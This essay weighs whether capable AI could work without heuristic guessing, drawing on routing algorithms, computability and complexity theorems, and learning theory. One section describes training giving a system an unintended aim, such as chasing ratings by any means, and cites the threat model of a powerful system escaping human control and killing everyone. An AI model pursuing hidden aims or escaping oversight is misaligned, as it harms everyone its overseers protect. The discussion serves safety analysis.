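# Whether capable AI can be built without heuristic guessing

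## What guessing means in an AI system, and why some want to rule it out

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing a step or forming a belief. It tends to work, but there is no proof that it works in the case at hand. Artificial intelligence (AI) has used heuristics since the 1950s. Early chess programs used them to choose which moves to examine more closely. The neural networks behind today's language models are entirely heuristic, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs tend to be good but does not prove that any single output is right.

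Some people who worry about AI safety would prefer systems that act only on what they can prove. The main objection is that any sufficiently capable system has to guess, so banning guessing would mean banning capable AI. The strength of that objection depends largely on what counts as a guess.

A heuristic guess is a step a system takes, or a belief it adopts, because similar ones tend to work, without proof that this one is right. The mathematician George Polya (2020) used "heuristic" in a similar way in *How to solve it*, a handbook of problem-solving first published in 1945. He described heuristic reasoning as "provisional and plausible only", and thought it good in itself and often unavoidable. He objected to confusing it with proof or, worse, passing it off as proof.

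A deductive method, by contrast, reaches conclusions only by explicit rules that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If every parcel over 20 kilograms needs two people and this parcel weighs 25, then this parcel needs two people. An exact method is slightly different. It is an algorithm whose answer, when it gives one, is certain to be correct, though only for the problem as stated. Long division is exact, and a child can use it without proving anything because someone has already proved that the procedure works for all numbers.

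### A delivery round of 20 stops

A van must leave a depot, visit 20 addresses and return. The dispatcher knows the distance between every pair of places and wants the shortest route. The simplest exact method measures every possible order of stops and keeps the shortest. There are 20 × 19 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so a computer that measured a billion per second would need about 77 years.

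It is tempting to conclude that exact methods are hopeless here, but that confuses exactness with brute force. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method that gets the same guaranteed answer with far less work. It fills in a table. For every set S of stops, and every stop k in that set, the table holds g(S, k), the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits everything in S and ends at k. Small sets come first, and each larger entry follows from smaller ones:

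g(S, k) = the minimum, over every other stop m in S, of g(S without k, m) + d(m, k)

where d(m, k) is the distance from m to k. The rule is safe because of a short argument. Suppose the best path through A, B and C that ends at C passes through B just before. Then its earlier part must be the best path through A that ends at B, since otherwise one could swap in a shorter beginning and improve the whole. So the method can throw the longer beginnings away for good, along with the enormous number of full routes that start with them. At the end it adds the trip home from each possible last stop and picks the smallest total.

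Twenty stops form about a million sets. Each set has at most 20 candidates for the last stop and at most 20 for the one before it, so there are at most about 20² × 2²⁰, or 4 × 10⁸, steps, which the same computer finishes in under half a second.

The relief is temporary because every extra stop slightly more than doubles the work, so 40 stops would take about three weeks and 60 stops more than 100,000 years. Other exact methods are much faster on many real maps, but planning a shortest round is still an intractable problem, meaning that every known exact method needs time that grows exponentially on the hardest cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the AI company OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve one particular problem. If the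 disproof holds up, it reopens questions about the speed of exact methods, but it would not by itself supply a fast one for delivery rounds.

A dispatcher in a hurry might instead use the heuristic of always driving to the nearest address not yet visited. Even on a single straight road, this can produce a longer route than necessary. If the stops are 1 kilometre east, 4 kilometres east and 1.5 kilometres west of the depot, the van goes to the nearer eastern stop, back to the western one, out to the far eastern one and home, a total of 13 kilometres. Visiting both eastern stops before turning round would take 11 kilometres.

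### Where the guess enters

The nearest-first rule can be used in two different ways. The dispatcher might use it only to find a first round, which is 13 kilometres long. An exact method can then drop any partial round as soon as it grows longer than 13 kilometres, and continue until it has found the shortest round and proved that no other is shorter. This is guessing in search, which means using unproved hunches to choose what to try next. A bad hunch wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in 1976 that for a system with limited processing resources, intelligence consists in choosing wisely what to do next, so that real solutions turn up early among the candidates.

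If the dispatcher instead prints the 13-kilometre round and hands it to the driver, that is guessing in acceptance, which means acting on an answer that nobody has proved correct. The rule and the route are the same as before, but the driver now follows the mistaken route.

Mathematicians have long kept guessing separate from proof. Polya compared plausible arguments to the scaffolding around a bridge, which the builders take down once the bridge can stand by itself. In one of his examples, somebody notices that the first four cubes add up to a square (1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100), tries a few more cases, finds squares each time and suspects a law. All of this is guesswork, but once the law is proved, how it was found no longer matters. Polya also thought the two attitudes supported each other, because the more carefully people check the finished argument, the more freely they may guess while looking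 for it.

The exact method's proof applies only to a table of distances, which may be out of date if, for example, a burst water main has closed the bridge since someone compiled it. Guessing in premises means relying on an unproved description of the world or of what is wanted. The description of what is wanted can also be wrong. Perhaps the customers do not care about kilometres, and the stop with the frozen food should come first. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and a system can satisfy it perfectly even if it is mistaken.

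Better algorithms cannot remove this last sort of guess. Polya observed that mathematics has a higher authority than observation and induction, which is rigorous proof, and that the physical sciences have none. The dispatcher can phone the highways office or send a drone to get better evidence that the bridge is open, but cannot prove it the way one proves a theorem.

Recent mathematics by AI contains all three kinds of guess. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal model found arguments for ten open problems and then formalised each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. However much guessing the search involved, the proofs were checked before anyone had to rely on them. In October 2026 the company released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts. Only about 42 per cent of the main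 results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI granted that some of the others might be flawed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours. OpenAI called the collection raw research data, so whoever builds on an unchecked result makes the guess in acceptance. It may be a good guess, since Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expected most of the proofs to turn out correct or repairable.

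Even a checked proof leaves room for a mistaken premise. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reported. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, so the harm is probably small. But a reader who took the Lean check as confirming the paper's argument was assuming that the code matched the paper, which no computer had checked.

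### The case for a ban

The case for banning guessing rests on what the heuristics inside modern systems are like and on what people may one day let those systems control, rather than on minor errors such as a van driving two kilometres too far.

One complaint is that hardly anyone understands the rules that training produces. A programmer can read the nearest-first rule and work out where it fails, but learned rules are spread over a great many numbers, with no line of code to read. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) points out that because the components of such a system are hard to interpret, engineers usually do not know how to make large changes to it and can only adjust it gradually by giving it more experience.

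Opaque rules also make it hard to know where good behaviour stops. In *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) tested a language model of the time on the Linda problem, a classic psychology puzzle that describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The model never made this mistake in 100 trials that changed only the woman's name from the textbook version. The researchers then kept the logic but changed the story, showing the model a short paragraph about somebody's hobby and asking whether the writer more probably had a certain occupation, or that occupation and the hobby. The model chose wrongly in 73 per cent of trials, and in 96 per cent when they reworded the question again. It corrected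 itself when reminded of the rule. Newer models may well pass every version, but the worry remains that a perfect record on familiar cases can look like a grasp of the rule when it is something narrower.

The most serious complaint is that training can give a system an aim nobody chose. Training rewards outputs that score well, and different aims can produce the same scores. A dispatch system trained on customer ratings might learn to pursue prompt delivery, or it might learn to pursue high ratings by any means. The system behaves the same way under either aim until a situation arises in which they lead to different actions. If it has learned the wrong one, nobody can find that out by reading the code.

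How much this matters depends on the stakes, which some writers think include human extinction. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently powerful system with even a modest connection to the outside world would have little trouble making itself independent of human infrastructure, and could then kill everyone if its aims did not rule that out. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) This is his judgement, not a measurement, but anyone who finds it even fairly plausible will be unhappy with methods that usually work. A heuristic that is right 999 times in 1,000 has only about a 37 per cent chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without an error. That record is excellent for delivery rounds but poor if a single error is beyond repair.

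### Two different bans

People who argue about "provable" AI do not always say how strict a ban on guessing they mean. The strict ban forbids guessing in search, in acceptance and in premises. The ban on unproved answers is weaker because it allows guessing in search, though not in acceptance.

Under the strict ban, the dispatcher may not use the nearest-first rule even to get started. She may run the table-filling method, which follows a fixed order and involves no guessing, but she may not send the van out on the resulting route, because nobody has proved that the bridge is open. Taken literally, the strict ban limits a system to questions whose premises are given, such as those of pure mathematics. Even there, the system must go through the possible proofs in some fixed order, without favouring the promising ones.

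A ban on unproved answers lets a route planner guess freely during its search, provided that the route it returns is proved correct. The ban does not cover the premises of the proof. A route that is provably the shortest on an outdated map satisfies it, and so does a system proved to meet a badly chosen specification. People who favour this weaker rule therefore still need to explain where the premises come from.

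Kornai and colleagues' proposal comes closer to the weaker rule, and it has the same gap. They want mathematically certain safety guarantees instead of alignment, the attempt to fit AI to human values, because they think "human values" is not a well-defined target. Their experimental AI would run in a sealed environment where its only outside tool is a theorem prover, a program that builds proofs by explicit rules. Inside, learned components may supply what they call creativity and gut feelings. For the ethics, they draw on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent able to reason and act with purpose must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, or else contradict itself. Other researchers have run a formal version of that argument through a proof checker, which shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as they wrote them. The checker cannot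 settle whether a particular machine is the kind of agent the premises describe, or whether it would act on a conclusion it had derived, because these are questions about the world.

### The argument that capable systems must guess

There is an argument with three premises against either ban. Here, a capable system means one that matches skilled people over an open-ended range of tasks in limited time. Abstention means answering "I don't know" or taking no action.

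1. A capable system meets questions whose answers it cannot derive in time from what it knows.
2. It must often answer such questions rather than abstain.
3. An answer without a derivation is a guess.

Therefore a capable system guesses.

Whether capable AI can be built without guessing depends largely on what "capable" means. A flawless route planner does only one thing, and a machine that would take a thousand years to get everything right is too slow, so neither would show that it can.

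Premise 1 can hold for two separate reasons. Sometimes the system has all the facts but too little time, as with 60 stops and an hour until the van leaves. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, lists "calculative rationality" among the goals that designers might set, meaning that the agent would eventually return the best choice, but possibly too late to be useful. At other times the facts are missing, and no amount of computing will reveal whether the bridge is open. (Logic sets further limits that extra time does not remove.) Anyone who wants to reject the premise has to address both cases, and faster exact methods help only with the shortage of time.

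Premise 2 is more open to dispute than it looks, because the consequences of abstaining vary so much between tasks. A mathematician who leaves a conjecture open loses little, but a doctor with a patient in front of her cannot wait for a proof, and a car on a motorway can be dangerous if it stops. The premise therefore depends on the open-ended range of tasks in the definition, which includes some where a system cannot abstain for long. A defender of the ban on unproved answers can reply that a system which often abstains would still be useful. That may be true, but the defender has then given up the claim that the system is capable in the sense defined.

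A system might get round Premise 3, which seems true by definition, by deriving a probability instead of an answer. From a statistical model of road closures, it could calculate exactly that the bridge is open with probability 0.98, and then prove that crossing it gives the best expected result. Every step would be derived, but the premise that the statistical model describes this town this week would still be a guess. Something similar happens with what Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call bounded optimality, which requires an agent to do at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. They note that this standard is often hard to attain. Engineers might one day prove that a program meets it, but the program's individual answers would still be guesses.

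If the argument's premises hold, a capable system guesses somewhere, either in what it accepts or in its own premises. This does not mean it needs the opaque, learned heuristics that caused the alarm, because guesses can also follow rules that anyone can read, such as nearest-first.

This leaves room for two responses. The first is that explicit methods, written out so that people can inspect them, could match what learned heuristics do. Some supporters boldly reject premise 1 and hold that derivation could be made fast enough and knowledge complete enough. Others accept that the system will guess and ask only that it do so by rules people can read, which would address the complaint about opacity but not the demand for proof. The second response is to accept the whole argument and conclude that people should not build powerful systems, because such systems must guess and guesses made with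 that much power are too dangerous. Its supporters have to defend giving up the benefits of these systems and the hope that everyone else can be brought to do the same, but they don't need to show that a machine without heuristics could be any good.

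## What theorems show about the limits of deduction

Many theorems bear on the argument's first premise, that a capable system meets questions it cannot answer by deduction in time. Deduction clearly has limits, but it is less clear that guessing does better at those limits, because most of the same theorems apply to guessing too.

### Questions that no procedure can settle

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose there were such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H would always finish and correctly output "stops" or "runs for ever". We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine what P would do with its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H outputs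 "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". If we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about this run, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, provided a computer could recognise the axioms, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. A version of his result follows from Turing's. Suppose a set of axioms proves only true statements and settles whether each program stops. A computer could then do what the impossible H was meant to do, by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled the case. So some program runs for ever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. Adding this fact as a new axiom doesn't remove the limit, because the same argument applies to the larger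 set.

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether programs stop to every other property of what programs do, except properties that all programs share or that none has. Suppose a dispatcher wants a checker that recognises any program that will ever delete the customer list. If a program P never touches the list, adding a last line that deletes it creates a program that deletes the list if and only if P stops. A perfect checker for deletion would therefore also solve Turing's problem of deciding whether any given program stops.

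Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems of this sort in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They report, as consequences of Rice's theorem, that nobody can in general recognise in advance that a superintelligent system will do harm, or verify software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. They conclude that the limits of deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

Turing's proof rules out only a checker that must correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Particular programs can still be proved to halt, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be correct whenever it does give a verdict, and programmers can restrict themselves to programs it can handle.

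Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the stopping question answerable in principle. A machine whose next step depends on n bits has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. But with only 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For machines that people can build, the main obstacle is therefore the time this procedure takes.

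### Questions that take too long

Computer scientists usually study this obstacle through a problem called satisfiability. Suppose a depot has three drivers. Ana or Ben must work tomorrow, Cara must work if Ana does, and Ben and Cara cannot both work. Written as a formula, this is

(Ana or Ben) and (not Ana or Cara) and (not Ben or not Cara)

Each bracket is a clause, and the question is whether some assignment of yes or no to the variables makes every clause true. Here, Ana and Cara can work while Ben stays at home. Three variables allow only eight assignments, few enough to try them all. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

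As with the delivery round, there are exact methods other than trying every possibility, and exact programs solve many large formulas from industry. But nobody has found an exact method that is fast on every formula. "Fast" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, instead of doubling with every variable or two.

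Satisfiability matters because so many other problems can be translated into it. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, it can also quickly translate that problem into a satisfiability formula. One such problem is "Is there a round of these 60 stops shorter than 50 kilometres?", since a proposed round can be checked by adding up its length. Problems with quickly checkable solutions form the class NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and is at least as hard as any other problem there. A fast exact method for satisfiability would therefore give fast exact methods for timetables, delivery rounds and thousands of other problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for satisfiability.

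Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. (The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI says it has disproved, is a stronger conjecture about formulas with at most three variables per clause. It could be false while P ≠ NP was still true.)

#### When the shortest proof is too long

Deductive methods face a further difficulty when a formula has no solution. They have to prove that none exists, and the proof may be enormous, whereas a solution can be checked quickly.

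Resolution is a common way to write proofs that a logical formula has no solution, and it has a single rule. For example, "Ana works or Ben works" and "Ana doesn't work or Cara works" together imply "Ben works or Cara works", because Ben must work if Ana doesn't, and Cara must work if Ana does. In general, the rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, drops that variable from both and joins what remains with "or". If repeated use of the rule produces an empty clause, which has no alternatives left to make it true, the formula has no solution.

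Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, showed that even an obvious truth can require an extremely long resolution proof. If n pigeons go into n − 1 boxes, two of them must share. A formula with a yes/no variable for each pigeon-box pair can state that every pigeon has a box and no two share, and this formula has no solution. Haken proved that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest resolution proof of that fact. Worrell (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Resolution*, a lecture at Oxford, gives a two-page argument that the proof must have at least 2^(n/21) steps. For 2,100 pigeons that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Better search cannot get below this number, because no resolution proof with fewer steps exists. For 21 pigeons the bound is only two steps, so it is uninformative for small cases.

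The argument works by counting long clauses. After a rewriting that removes every "not", a clause is long if it mentions at least n²/8 of the variables, of which there are fewer than n². On average, a variable appears in at least an eighth of the long clauses, so some variable appears in at least that many. Suppose it is the one for pigeon 7 in box 3. Fixing pigeon 7 in box 3 makes every clause that mentions this possibility true, so those clauses drop out. What remains is a proof of the same fact for one pigeon and one box fewer, with at most seven eighths as many long clauses. After n/4 such steps, 3n/4 pigeons remain, and Worrell shows separately that any proof for them still contains at least one long clause. Since each step removes at least an eighth of the long clauses, the original proof must have had at least (8/7)^(n/4) of them, which is more than 2^(n/21).

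A person can see that the pigeons won't fit by counting them, but resolution has no way to express a count. Haken notes that extended resolution, which also allows new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones, has proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas. So his theorem applies to one style of proof, not to deduction in general. It is not known whether any style of proof has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. Extended resolution makes the search for a proof harder in one way, because there are endless possible abbreviations and the rules don't indicate which ones will help. Choosing among them is an obvious use for guessing.

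#### The price of leaving things unsaid

A system that acts in the world has to draw conclusions from a store of facts, and how long this takes depends on the kinds of facts the store may contain. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) compared the formats in use at the time. In full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement follows from the store. Without "all" and "some", such a procedure exists, but it is believed to need exponential time in the worst case. At the other extreme is an ordinary database, where a program can find how many computer science courses are listed by counting the rows.

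Suppose the university also knows that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373, which is already in the list, is the only computer science course with an odd number. This rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a computer science course, which brings the total to three. Counting database rows will not produce this answer, because a row cannot express "one or the other". Levesque and Brachman observed that the power of a logical language determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Each thing left open may double the number of cases to consider. In an example from slides for a later course by Brachman and Levesque (2005), 30 either-or statements about equations produce about a billion systems of equations to solve.

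A very small addition to a language can be enough to make deduction hard. Levesque and Brachman examined a language for describing types of people and things, in which a program has to decide whether one description covers another, as "person" covers "person whose every friend is a doctor". In the smaller version of the language, the time needed grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. They then added one operator that narrows a relation, so that a description can refer to "every male friend" and not just "every friend". With this operator, the problem becomes as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. In an earlier paper, *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), Brachman and Levesque had called the amount of computation needed "perilously sensitive" to such changes.

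A database avoids all this partly by assuming that its list is complete and that different names refer to different courses. These assumptions are often reasonable, but they are guesses used as premises.

How much the worst case matters depends on how long the user can wait for an answer. Levesque and Brachman thought a mathematician with an open problem might happily let a theorem prover run for months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining and where its umbrella is before it can go out must not stall on a logically awkward detail. One could give the robot a time limit, after which its reasoning program outputs "unknown". They granted that this was better than a wrong answer or none, but called it a pseudo-solution because nobody could then specify which questions the robot could answer. That would depend on the quirks of a particular program and no longer on what the robot's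 facts implied.

### Answers that do not follow from the facts

More computing time does not help when the facts do not determine the answer. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience logically implies anything about the next case. The fact that the future has resembled the past so far supports a prediction only if one already assumes that it will continue to do so.

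A driver wants to predict whether a bridge will be jammed from whether it is term-time, whether it is before nine and whether it is raining. She has seen six of the eight possible combinations, and in those the bridge was jammed exactly when it was both term-time and before nine. The two she has not seen are a rainy term-time morning before nine and a rainy holiday after nine. A sensible method ignores the rain and predicts a jam in the first case and a clear road in the second. A contrary method predicts the opposite in both. All four possible outcomes for the two unseen cases are consistent with what she has seen, so she cannot deduce from her observations which method is right.

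| Term-time, before nine, rain | Holiday, after nine, rain | Sensible method: correct | Contrary method: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| jammed | jammed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| jammed | clear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| clear | jammed | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| clear | clear | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

If all four are equally likely, each method gets one prediction right on average, and so does tossing a coin. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise it, all methods of learning from examples perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

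The theorem's condition is very strong, so learning can still work, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean otherwise. If every rule for the bridge were equally likely, the past would carry no information about unseen cases, but nothing suggests that the world is like that. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do beat others once one assumes more structure, for instance that simple rules are likelier than complicated ones. The driver's preference for ignoring the rain is such an assumption. It is probably a good one, but she did not deduce it from her six observations.

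This supports the premise that capable systems face questions they cannot answer by deduction more firmly than any argument about running time does, because it does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP or on rare or contrived cases. A purely deductive system that had seen the driver's six cases could not predict the seventh. It would have to abstain unless someone gave it an extra premise about how the world tends to behave, and that premise would be a guess.

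#### How complicated a good predictor must be

If a single short premise could serve as a general recipe for learning, people could write it down, study it and trust it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), which first appeared in 2006, proves that there are limits to what such a recipe can achieve if it is computable. Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and allowed predictors unlimited time and data.

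Every predictor fails on some sequence. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence at every step, just as H was wrong about D. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg showed that such predictors exist and need to be only slightly longer than this minimum.

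Legg then proved that, for large enough n, no one can prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n. A program could search through all the proofs in a formal system until it found one showing that some predictor has this ability, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, because it would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would print a predictor that, by the previous result, no program that short can produce. So for large n no such proof exists, even though the predictors do. Legg estimated that for reasonable formal systems the limit comes at a complexity on the order of 1,000. He concluded that developing very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental.

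This means that under a ban on guessing, nobody could justify accepting a sufficiently general predictor by proving how general it is. Proofs of more modest claims are still possible, for example that a certain predictor learns every repeating sequence. The result also doesn't favour opaque systems over readable ones, because a million lines of plain rules are complex in Legg's sense too.

The sequences behind these theorems are also very strange. Legg showed that one short, fixed predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program can compute the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. That covers any sequence a person is ever likely to compute. However, the predictor runs every program of up to n digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so it would be useless in practice. The difficulty in predicting the patterns people care about is therefore again a shortage of time,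 not the lack of a short general method.

### Guessers face the same worst cases

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can solve an NP-hard problem, so a fast heuristic for one will sometimes give wrong answers. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, therefore rejected a common argument in cognitive science, that an intelligent system must solve NP-hard problems by heuristics because exact methods are too slow. They also showed that the heuristics' errors are hard to limit.

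If P ≠ NP, every fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem fails on infinitely many inputs. If one failed on only finitely many, someone could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and have the computer check it before running the heuristic. The table and the heuristic together would be a fast exact method, which P ≠ NP rules out.

A fast heuristic whose answers were always close to the right one would also give a fast exact method. Suppose that for any formula with 100 variables a heuristic produced an assignment that differed from the best one in at most three places. Only 166,750 other assignments lie within three changes of a given one, and a computer can check them all in a moment and pick the best. That number grows only as the cube of the number of variables, so the check stays fast for longer formulas. Having a set of heuristics, one of which is right in each case, doesn't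 help either. A computer could run them all, and if it could also quickly recognise the right answer among the results, it would have solved the problem exactly.

Accepting a lower standard of answer does not necessarily make a problem tractable either. Van Rooij and colleagues considered two relaxed versions of satisfiability. One requires a yes-or-no answer that is right more often than a coin toss by some fixed margin. The other requires an assignment that makes some chosen number of clauses true, rather than as many as possible. Both remain intractable if certain widely believed conjectures hold.

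Some problems, by contrast, are easy to solve perfectly. If no clause has more than two variables, as in the drivers' roster, resolution produces only clauses with at most two variables. With 100 drivers there are only about 20,000 of these, so an exact method soon runs out of new conclusions, which settles the question. The restriction on clause size makes these problems easy without any tolerance for error.

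The same difficulty arises with probabilities. A system that cannot derive whether the bridge is open might try to derive how likely it is, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of events, such as a burst main, a closed bridge and a late van, with tables showing each event's probability given the events that directly influence it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, and *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains why. One can build a satisfiability formula into a network by letting a fair coin set each variable and adding an event that happens exactly when every clause is true. That event has a probability above zero if and only if the formula has a solution.

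Rough estimates run into the same difficulty. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true value would be zero only when the true value is zero, so it would show whether the formula has a solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding an estimate within a fixed margin above or below the true value is also NP-hard. Huggins adds that methods using random samples face the same difficulty unless another widely held belief about computation is false.

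Here too, the solution was to restrict the problems. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, pointed out that the hardness results concern networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. According to Huggins, they gave a fast sampling method for networks in which the circumstances never change an event's probability by too large a factor. The event built from a formula breaks this condition because its probability is either 0 or 1, depending on the coins.

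#### What one would have to assume

Worst-case theorems alone do not show that a system which guesses will do better than one which deduces. That conclusion also needs an assumption about the problems that actually occur. Kwisthout and van Rooij explain how to support such an assumption in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. They say that anyone who claims that approximation makes a hard problem manageable should define what counts as a good approximation and name the features that make real cases easy, then prove that the approximation is fast when those features are present and give evidence that real cases have them.

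One example is a system that looks for the best explanation of some observations when many background facts are unknown. Each way of filling in those facts is a possible world, and the goal is to find the explanation that is best in the most worlds. A system that guesses can fill in the facts at random, work out the best explanation for that world, repeat the process and take a majority vote. Suppose there are only two candidate explanations. If one is best in nine worlds out of ten, 15 samples are enough to keep the risk of a wrong answer below 1 per cent. If it is best in only 51 worlds out of 100, a standard bound gives about 23,000 samples, and the number rises steeply as the margin shrinks further.

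Each sample also takes time, which depends heavily on treewidth, a measure of how far the network's connections are from being local. For events that either happen or don't, the time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the treewidth. A treewidth of 5 multiplies the time by 32, and a treewidth of 50 by about 10¹⁵. So guessing works well if the unknown facts rarely matter and the connections are mostly local. Kwisthout and van Rooij offered some indirect evidence that human reasoning meets these conditions, but knew of no study that had directly confirmed that the unknown facts rarely matter.

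The argument against a ban on guessing would still require evidence of real tasks on which guesses are usually right but every exact method is too slow. The features that help a guesser may help an exact method just as much. Two-variable clauses make perfect answers quick to compute, and in the explanation example, low treewidth lets the system work out each sampled world exactly.

Guesses do not always have to come out right, since a capable system only has to match skilled people, who are not good at the worst cases either. Levesque and Brachman thought that people can reason with very incomplete information when they must, but only by switching into a kind of puzzle-solving mode, and that in ordinary life they handle even simple either-or statements poorly. That makes it plausible that most everyday problems are easier than the worst cases, but it leaves open whether guessing or deduction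 suits them better. Levesque and Brachman complained in 1985 that nobody seemed able to say what an average case is, and without that, the only way to find out is to run both kinds of method on the same real problems.

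## What a reasoner gains by being allowed to be wrong

A deductive system that cannot settle a question in time has to abstain, but under premise 2 of the argument against a ban on guessing, a capable system often has to answer anyway. Alan Turing discussed this problem in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing. He imagined a critic who thinks machines cannot be intelligent because of theorems showing that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine given this task must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and should eventually find an answer. Turing replied that the machine deserved fair play, and that its builders could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques,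 but people tend to overlook this and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on how much intelligence a machine might show if nobody claimed it was infallible.

Any machine can avoid mistakes by never answering, so Turing's remark applies only to machines that have to answer. He did not work out how often a machine that is never wrong would have to abstain, or what it would gain by risking a wrong answer. Later theorems give partial answers.

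### One problem, many descriptions

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem called the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. They treat an AI system as a computer program, with unlimited time and memory, that receives a sentence describing a problem and returns an answer. Different sentences can describe the same problem. For example, someone could say that John is 178 centimetres tall and Lisa 179 and ask who is taller, or could begin with an argument between the two and give the heights in the opposite order. A person would answer "Lisa" both times. A system reasons consistently if it answers correctly however the problem is worded. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to do this, because otherwise an interrogator could tell it from a person.

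A sentence can describe a number by giving a program that computes it to any precision, returning for each n a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number. The rewordings that cause trouble swap one such program for another that computes the same number. For example, one program for the number 1 always returns 1, while another returns 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

The paper's main example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. If the first delivers 1/10 per second and the second 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If both deliver 1/2 per second, any split of the two seconds between them is right. In a simplified version, the first rate is fixed at exactly 1/2 and only the second varies. The only problem in this version with more than one right answer is the one where the second rate is also 1/2.

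Suppose first that each problem has only one permitted description. Then a program can always be right. It stores the description of the tie along with an answer. For any other description, it computes the second rate more and more precisely until the value is clearly above or below 1/2, which must happen eventually.

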